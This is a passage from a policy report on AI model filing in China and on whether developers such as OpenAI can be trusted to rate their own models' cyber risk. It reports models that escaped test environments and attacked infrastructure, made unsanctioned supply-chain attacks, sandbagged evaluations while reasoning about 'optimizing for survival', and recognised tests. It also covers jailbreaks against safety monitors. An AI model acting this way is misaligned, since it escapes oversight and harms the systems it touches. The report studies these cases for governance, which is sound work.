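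The provider makes the first judgement, and the regulator can disagree. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through the review. Bit Wise concluded that it generally covers every generative AI product open to the public. Industry insiders reported that it may also cover some products meant only for business customers. Accounts differed on whether companies start the review themselves or wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to request it.

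A company that is unsure whether it must file can ask its provincial cyberspace office, but the Interim Measures offer no formal ruling. A company still in doubt has good reason to file. Regulators are running a campaign against unfiled models, among other violations, and Huawei has added a check for filings to its app store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

### Algorithm filing, model filing and registration

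Chinese regulators run three procedures with similar names. One of them, algorithm filing, began in March 2022 with the recommendation algorithms behind news feeds and video apps. A provider fills in an online form within ten working days of launching its service and attaches a report assessing its own algorithm. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed considered the filing largely a formality.

Model filing, officially the filing of a generative AI service, is much harder. It takes place before launch and includes tests by officials. Article 17 contains little sign of this procedure because it mostly repeats the older wording on algorithms. Regulators developed the stricter procedure in practice, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that formal law-making "may follow later".

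Registration is for an app or feature that directly calls a model someone else has already filed. If a travel company builds a chatbot on a model DeepSeek has filed, the travel company registers the chatbot. Local cyberspace offices handle registration, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published on 20 November. The travel company must also show its users which model the chatbot relies on.

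### One application from start to finish

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes model filing in six steps. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office for a form, prepares its documents, assesses its own service and submits everything to the office. The provincial office then reviews and tests the service, and the CAC in Beijing reviews it again.

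For the assessment, companies have relied on TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A company can assess its own service or hire an outside assessor, according to the translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). If it does its own assessment, three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of checking legality. A company that fails a requirement must explain why, and can also argue that a different measure achieves the same effect or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later.

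The application includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must also provide test accounts with and without its additional content moderation, so officials can see what the model produces without that moderation.

The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service fails, the office explains what needs to change, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model before trying again. If it passes, the office sends the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents and carries out a technical review. The company receives a filing number if the CAC approves and has to start a new filing if it doesn't.

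The state therefore decides whether a service crosses the threshold, and the developer's own score is only part of the evidence. Little is known about what the officials test. Bit Wise's interviewees agreed that control of content would be central, and some said that the CAC had hired outside agencies to run the tests. They disagreed on whether all provincial offices run tests or some only forward the documents.

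### Sample sizes and pass rates

The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the technical document's requirements on 1 November 2025 but kept the main pass rates. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies are legally free to ignore. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation, so an applicant that missed the pass rates would probably have trouble getting a filing number.

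Companies under review helped write the standard. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's translation of it, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations, alongside universities and state institutes. The developer also assembles its own bank of test questions, although officials can use different ones.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
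| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content in answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed harms |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

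The standard gives the 90% rate in its main text and the two refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods. The content test applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a developer can't reach 90% by adding a filter at the end. The model must pass once with people judging the answers and once with software judging them. TC260-003 required two separate software checks, one using keywords and one using a classification model.

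The third test stops developers from passing the second with a model that refuses every question. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture and history, among other subjects, so a chatbot that avoids all talk of politics would fail.

A model can meet these averages and still fail seriously in a single category. Suppose Model A's maker uses the smallest permitted banks and the minimum number of questions about promoting terrorism, which is 50 of the 2,000 in the content bank and 20 of the 500 in the bank of questions to refuse. A random sample of 1,000 questions from the first bank would contain, on average, 25 of these questions, and a sample of 300 from the second would contain 12.

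If Model A gave a harmful answer to every terrorism question but handled all the others perfectly, it would score:

- content: (1,000 − 25) / 1,000 = 97.5%, against a pass mark of 90%
- refusals: (300 − 12) / 300 = 96%, against a pass mark of 95%

Model A would pass both tests. An official who saw those answers would surely object, but would be relying on their own judgement rather than the published rates.

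### What the tests measure

The standard divides its 31 harms into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, damage to the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement. Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

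A developer needs at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 harms in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the other 14. The first two groups therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular harms.

No item on the list deals specifically with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for making a pathogen might count as a danger to health or as content that other laws prohibit. But the test only counts bad answers. Unlike the 42% score in the earlier examples, it doesn't measure how much further a biology graduate would get with the model's help.

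TC260-003 advised providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent section.

### Binding rules and advisory documents

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks such as loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that developers and users grade risks and take countermeasures. But the framework is guidance, so a company can't be fined for departing from it.

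The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI applies mostly to the government. The article commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It does not set a capability level at which developers must stop.

| Document | Legal status | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
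| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | No risk threshold |
| TC260-003, 2024 | Technical guidance used in filing | General advice, no test |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard used in filing | No risk threshold |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Advisory | Describes the risks and recommends countermeasures |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force 2026 | Binding | General commitment to monitoring and supervision |

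*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a third version of the framework came out in September 2026 and extends to open-source models and AI agents. The article's summary states that the framework "mandates" controls, which is probably too strong, because a framework of this kind normally becomes binding only if a law or formal regulation adopts its content.

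The main new binding rules of 2026 instead cover AI services that imitate human interaction. The CAC and four other departments issued them as interim measures in April, as GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports. They took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The measures require providers to manage safety from deployment to the end of the service, and they restrict the sharing of users' conversations.

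None of these binding rules sets a risk threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but that may change. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, announced on 3 November 2026 that the government was speeding up work on an AI law and would create safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers would also have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

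For now, developers fill this gap with their own release restrictions. DeepSeek has published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to Ma's (2026) *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax found that its M4 model could chain software vulnerabilities to escape a test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. The company restricted some capabilities in the public release and planned to offer them separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions.

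A Chinese developer's decisions under its own safety policy resemble those of a developer under California's SB 53, but they have less legal force because the Interim Measures don't require the developer to write such a policy or follow it.

### Approvals, delays and removals

Providers had completed 1,245 model filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Officials therefore cleared about 50 new services a month in 2026, up from about 37 a month in 2025.

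The average filing in Beijing takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which reports on a city press conference. Beijing had introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants to speed up the process. The city government's figure may not hold elsewhere and presumably leaves out applicants that never finished.

The CAC publishes successful filings but not refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really "fail" because it can always adjust its model and try again, though some may be stuck in this cycle for a long time. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that the country had 305 models and that about 45% had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily blocked the rest, since academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

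Removals are better documented. In its first phase, the campaign that began in April 2026 led to action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Xinhua's report gives no breakdown, so the number removed for lack of a filing is unknown. The campaign also targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content.

App stores have enforced the rules too. On 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences required to operate in China. So a developer can lose its users without a formal decision from the CAC.

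### Internal use and open weights

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes research and internal use, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains. A company can therefore develop a model and use it for its own research or programming without filing it. It doesn't have to send the CAC anything like the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send to California.

The rules are less clear for open-weight models. The measures regulate the use of a model to provide content to the public, and a developer that only posts weights for download may not be doing that. On this reading, DeepSeek needs a filing for its chatbot but not for publishing the weights. A company that downloads the weights and runs its own public chatbot would have to go through the process itself.

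TC260-003 indirectly controlled foundation models by requiring anyone who built a service on another company's model to choose one that had completed the filing. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat that requirement. It does require providers of models that run on a phone or other device to push security updates and keep lists of blocked keywords current. A developer can't do either for a copy that someone else has downloaded and modified.

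MiniMax's decision about M4 matters because, once a developer publishes the weights of a model with dangerous hacking abilities, people can still use those abilities after the developer withdraws its own chatbot. Officials decide on the chatbot through the filing process, but the decision to publish the weights, which has more lasting effects, appears to remain with the developer.

### Remedies against a refusal

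Scholars disagree about whether model filing amounts to a licence. In the passages that Bit Wise quotes, Angela Huyue Zhang reports that many firms now merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators treat the process more like licensing because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. The steps in Guangzhou's guide and the official tests that Bit Wise describes support Sheehan's view.

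China's Administrative Licensing Law requires an authority that refuses a licence to give its reasons in writing and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. Officials call the pre-release procedure for AI services a filing, so they may not consider themselves bound by those duties to developers.

Under China's general administrative law, a company can normally ask for reconsideration within 60 days or sue within six months. If the CAC made the decision, the request would probably go back to the CAC. A court can annul an unlawful decision and order the authority to decide again, but it wouldn't normally clear the service.

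A developer may struggle to get that far. A provincial office that returns an application with a list of changes can say it hasn't refused anything. The developer could reply that a procedure that keeps its product off the market is in substance a licence, and that ministries lack the power to create licences through their own rules. This is a serious argument, but the developer would have to make it against the regulator that will review its next model. No company appears to have tried it in a public case.

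### The official case and its critics

Chinese officials present safety rules as a condition for rapid development. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a state news agency commentary reprinted by Legal Daily, argues that the aim is not to shackle AI. It quotes President Xi Jinping comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Wang has promised transition periods, guidance for companies and regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under supervision.

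Testing before release has a clear advantage over the American approach because a developer in a hurry can't approve its own service or attract users by setting a lower pass mark than its rivals. Officials can also examine the unfiltered model before millions of people start using it.

Supporters can point to a growing industry as evidence that the burden of filing is bearable. The rising number of filings is better evidence of this than China's share of open-model downloads, because a developer may not need to file a model before publishing its weights. ifeng cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that put China's share of global downloads of open models at 17.1% over the past year, ahead of the United States at 15.8%.

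Some Chinese scholars want a lighter process. In October 2026, several institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published a draft AI law for discussion. According to scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, had already promised in August 2024 to improve the filing process and reduce costs for companies.

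Foreign critics object more to the purpose of the tests. In its introduction to TC260-003, CSET notes that other countries share China's concerns about bias, privacy and copyright, but that guidelines on questions about Chinese politics and history are specific to a "tightly censored" internet. A chatbot might refuse to answer a question about a political scandal for reasons unrelated to safety.

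Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system might become a powerful tool for governing risks from frontier AI. Officials already get access to unreleased models and can hold them back, so they would mainly need new tests and people able to run them. Both are hard to supply, and staff who can recognise banned political content can't necessarily judge a study of pathogen production.

CSET also doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. Filings have since risen more than sixfold, from 190 in August 2024. Sorting applications by risk would help if "high-risk" came to include dangerous capabilities as well as a large audience.

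The secrecy of the process is harder to defend. Officials could keep the flexible rules that let them respond to new products and still publish the number of refusals and the main reasons for them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews stop unsafe services or mainly delay them.

### Model A as a public chatbot and as an internal model

Suppose a Chinese company wants to offer its Model A as a public chatbot. The model's size and the company's revenue don't matter, and Model B would go through the same process. The company samples 1,000 of Model A's answers and finds that 930 (93%) are free of the listed harms. Model A also refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse and 9 of the 300 it should answer, so it passes all three tests of its output.

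The provincial office then uses the unfiltered test account and gets several answers it considers politically unacceptable. The maker retrains the model and applies again. The office passes the application to the CAC, which issues a number, and the chatbot opens to the public. The maker never has to mention its biology study or explain why it chose a limit of 45%.

A university might later find that graduates using Model A complete 58% of the steps to making a pathogen. No Chinese standard defines that score as too high, but the CAC could still inspect the service. If it found that the chatbot was giving users illegal content, it could order the maker to correct the problem, and suspend the service if the maker refused or the violation was serious. A victim could also sue, but would have to show fault as well as harm, because the Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to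 software-based generative AI, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

Suppose the maker keeps Model A for its own staff, who use it to write code and design the next model. The Interim Measures do not apply, so the maker needs no filing and faces no official tests. If Model A learned to evade its developer's monitoring, the CAC would have no occasion under these measures to find out until the maker decided to offer the model to the public.

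## Can developers be trusted to judge their own models?

In China, the EU, California and New York, developers are the first to judge whether their models could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Regulators in California and New York cannot replace that judgement with their own, so regulation in both states depends heavily on how well and how honestly developers judge.

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the company's own framework required for one model. In September, OpenAI gave another model the framework's most severe rating, after delaying some training runs.

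### What developers know and what they stand to gain

A developer can watch its model at work long before any outsider sees it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. An outside evaluator with only the old tests would have missed the failures too.

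Developers can also act quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results, and was already pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A regulator that had to request documents and wait for the company's reply could hardly have acted as fast.

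OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for "identifying progress in capability" and planning the company's response. It also promises "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient".

Critics mostly accept that developers know more about their own models, but object that a developer writes the rules, applies them and profits from a lenient reading. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up SB 53's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

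Competition can also lead developers to loosen the plan itself. Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model above "medium" risk. It then changed its framework to allow the release of "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. The company would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. One argument for this exception is that a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But the exception also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

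### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a High model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

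OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity.

In cybersecurity, High means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three benchmarks for these skills. One simulates 15 network attacks, and a model passes each if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 (80%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8 (53%). On a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex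 scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%.

The model was the first to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three benchmarks. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was that capable. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule out the possibility.

Results from outside tests were more mixed. Irregular, an AI security company, found that the model succeeded in 86% of its network attack simulations, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The new model did slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%), and it solved none of a harder set of multi-stage attack challenges. A developer that wanted to avoid the High rating could have pointed to the weaker results, so OpenAI deserves some credit for giving the model that rating despite the doubt.

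### The dispute over the missing safeguards

The Midas Project disputed OpenAI's view of what the rating required, not the rating itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued a High cyber rating triggered special safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment, which would violate the company's framework and therefore SB 53.

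OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". In a note near the end of the system card, it had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It wrote that the wording could give the impression that every "internal deployment" (the company's own use) of a High cyber model needed the safeguards, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities of a model". OpenAI said it meant to require the safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods.

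The two readings lead to different rules:

- Midas Project: High cyber capability is enough to require the safeguards.
- OpenAI: High cyber capability and long-range autonomy must both be present.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, rejected OpenAI's explanation after reading the documents. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

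The case probably depends on which reading is right, because OpenAI conceded much of the rest in the system card. It monitored internal use of the model asynchronously, so the monitors could discover harm without preventing it. The company acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had followed its framework.

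OpenAI's reading also has a weakness, since it exempts GPT-5.3-Codex from the safeguards for lacking long-range autonomy, an ability the company could not yet measure well. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had neither robust tests nor a threshold for the ability. Its April 2025 update had listed long-range autonomy only as a "research category", an area for which it was still developing threat models and evaluations.

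Some of the evidence in the system card also pointed towards greater autonomy. OpenAI thought the network attack results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after working on difficult security tasks for tens of hours. The Midas Project noted that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex could have sabotaged OpenAI's research unnoticed, which would take more than persistence on an assigned task.

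However, OpenAI treated uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable test for it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have had to apply the safeguards under its own reading of the framework.

The safety lab Apollo Research tested how well GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage AI research when instructed to, using short machine-learning tasks. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo found little covert deception, but the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests of its abilities in subjects such as biology or chemistry. OpenAI concluded that it did not yet have evidence that the model was prone to the kind of misalignment that would make internal use dangerous.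 That conclusion is defensible, given how rare and limited the behaviour was, but a sceptical outsider could have asked for safeguards based on the same facts.

### Who interprets an ambiguous framework

If California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, a court would have to interpret the company's safety framework. It might start with the published words, since neither the public nor the state can check what the company privately meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. The reason for that rule also applies to a safety framework, even though it isn't a contract, because developers already have an incentive to write vaguely.

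OpenAI could reply that it disclosed its interpretation on the day of release and had a sensible reason for it. A model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape or sabotage its developer, however good it is at hacking. But an honest misreading of its own framework would not give OpenAI a complete defence under SB 53.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Unless the state sues, the developer's interpretation prevails in practice. In the EU, the AI Office could question such an interpretation itself.

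### Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's next major decision went against its immediate commercial interest. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
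- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

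The company also accepted delays and extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

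OpenAI had other reasons for caution that summer. It made the pauses partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rating a model Critical also advertises its power to customers. Still, a company that cared only about speed could have kept Astra at High for a few more weeks while it gathered evidence, and few outsiders could have objected.

OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, after finding that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm," but limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. The company had given the model a rating that went against its own interest, and then also made the finding that allowed the launch.

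### What the British tests added

The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, tested the capability finding in late 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

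| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier model) | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate there is at least 78%. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

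Nobody was defending the network in the test, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure capability but shows little about what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

Irregular's tests of the first Astra model support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on multi-stage attacks, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the challenges in this suite. On a separate set of tasks involving real software and hardware, Astra's success rate on the hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but it solved none of the "elite" ones, a limit that OpenAI's perfect score on its chosen benchmark had not shown.

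Outside evaluators broadly confirmed OpenAI's findings about Astra's capabilities, but they did so late. The British results came out three months after OpenAI first rated Astra as Critical and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. A regulator that waited for such a test before requiring safeguards would have left the model without them for months.

### Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

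Outside tests give less support to developers' judgements about safeguards and behaviour. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked testers to find universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get round a model's safeguards. They spent 1,375 hours testing a monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests and found 6 complete jailbreaks. In a further 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases where the monitor failed to block something it should have.

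The AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%, so an attacker would typically need many retries.

OpenAI decided to release the model despite the jailbreaks its testers had found. It planned to fix them and relied on other layers of protection, including monitoring to detect and ban people who misused the model. The low success rate per attempt makes that argument plausible, and OpenAI published the evidence against its own safeguards. But "sufficiently minimized" is a judgment, and a regulator could read the same results and ask the company to fix the jailbreaks first.

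OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, reached conclusions about GPT-6 Astra that are harder to reconcile. OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs. But on 28 September the Institute reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other systems rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

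Both findings can be true, because a model may stay within its limits in one setting and exceed them in another. OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope and then tested it on situations like the one that had just embarrassed the company. Even if a model made no attempt to exceed its scope in 100 runs, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%, which matters for a model that performs millions of tasks.

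This pattern supports a narrower kind of trust than either side in the February dispute proposed. OpenAI was willing to report a dangerous capability, and outsiders mostly agreed with its findings. But it relied much more on its own reading of unclear standards when it decided which safeguards a rating required and whether they worked.

### Changes to OpenAI's framework since January 2026

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI called the "in conjunction with" condition a clarification and said it would make it more explicit in a later version. If a court considered the condition new, OpenAI would have changed its framework in the same document that announced a model affected by the change. The reason it gave was that the old wording did not express what it had meant.

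In August, however, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework because of the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for every use of tools by Astra. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

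By the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. The evaluation addresses the same danger as the safeguards in the February dispute. It makes the Midas Project's concern about internal use look well founded, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the same check, since OpenAI adopted it for more capable models.

OpenAI introduced the monitoring rules before rewriting the framework, which it promised to do later. That was sensible in an emergency, but the company could probably have dropped the new rules without breaking its published framework, so California would have had little to enforce. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal terms of the EU and California and explains how the company assesses systemic risk, drawing on model tests, outside research and consultation with experts. Anyone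 checking OpenAI's promises may need to read both frameworks.

OpenAI no longer argues that the existing law is enough and has asked California to strengthen SB 53, after opposing the state's earlier efforts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It may want a stricter law partly because the law would also bind its competitors.

### Models that recognise a test

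All of these findings depend on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or odd responses from a simulated tool can reveal to a model that it is in a test.

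A model's ability to recognise tests affects some results more than others. A model cannot pretend to break into a hardened network, so Astra's success in the British test is solid evidence of its ability, whether or not it recognised the simulation. Good behaviour and low scores are weaker evidence, because a model may behave well when it suspects a test, or underperform when it expects a high score to restrict its release. Apollo found signs of the second problem in GPT-5.3-Codex, which in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A finding that a model has crossed a risk threshold is therefore more reliable than a finding that it has not.

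A regulator would face the same problem. If the Commission's experts repeated the biology study of Model A and got the same 42% as its maker, their independent result would rule out bias by the developer, but the model could still have held back both times.

Evaluators can try to read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute has also had trouble controlling its own tests. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and had resumed most of its evaluation work by the start of October. A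 law that relied on a single state evaluator would have had a gap in testing during those weeks.

Records of real use can reveal some behavior that tests miss, because a model is less likely to treat ordinary work as a test. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use for this purpose. Developers hold these records, so outsiders who see only test results will know less than the company. The EU's rules on evaluations let the Commission demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, which may include such records, while SB 53 gives California only the developer's summary.

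## Who should be able to move the threshold?

The EU, California and New York decide which developers to supervise mainly by training compute, but any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If growth has continued at that rate, and the EU's threshold had risen with it since negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the threshold would now be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 operations instead of 10^25.

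### Routes to a new number

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which favours a lower threshold. But if the aim is to cover only the leading firms, more efficient hardware favours a higher one, because it lets more firms afford a large training run.

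The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act under Article 97. It consults experts from the member states and adopts the act, and then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months or block the change, but neither can rewrite it. They can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

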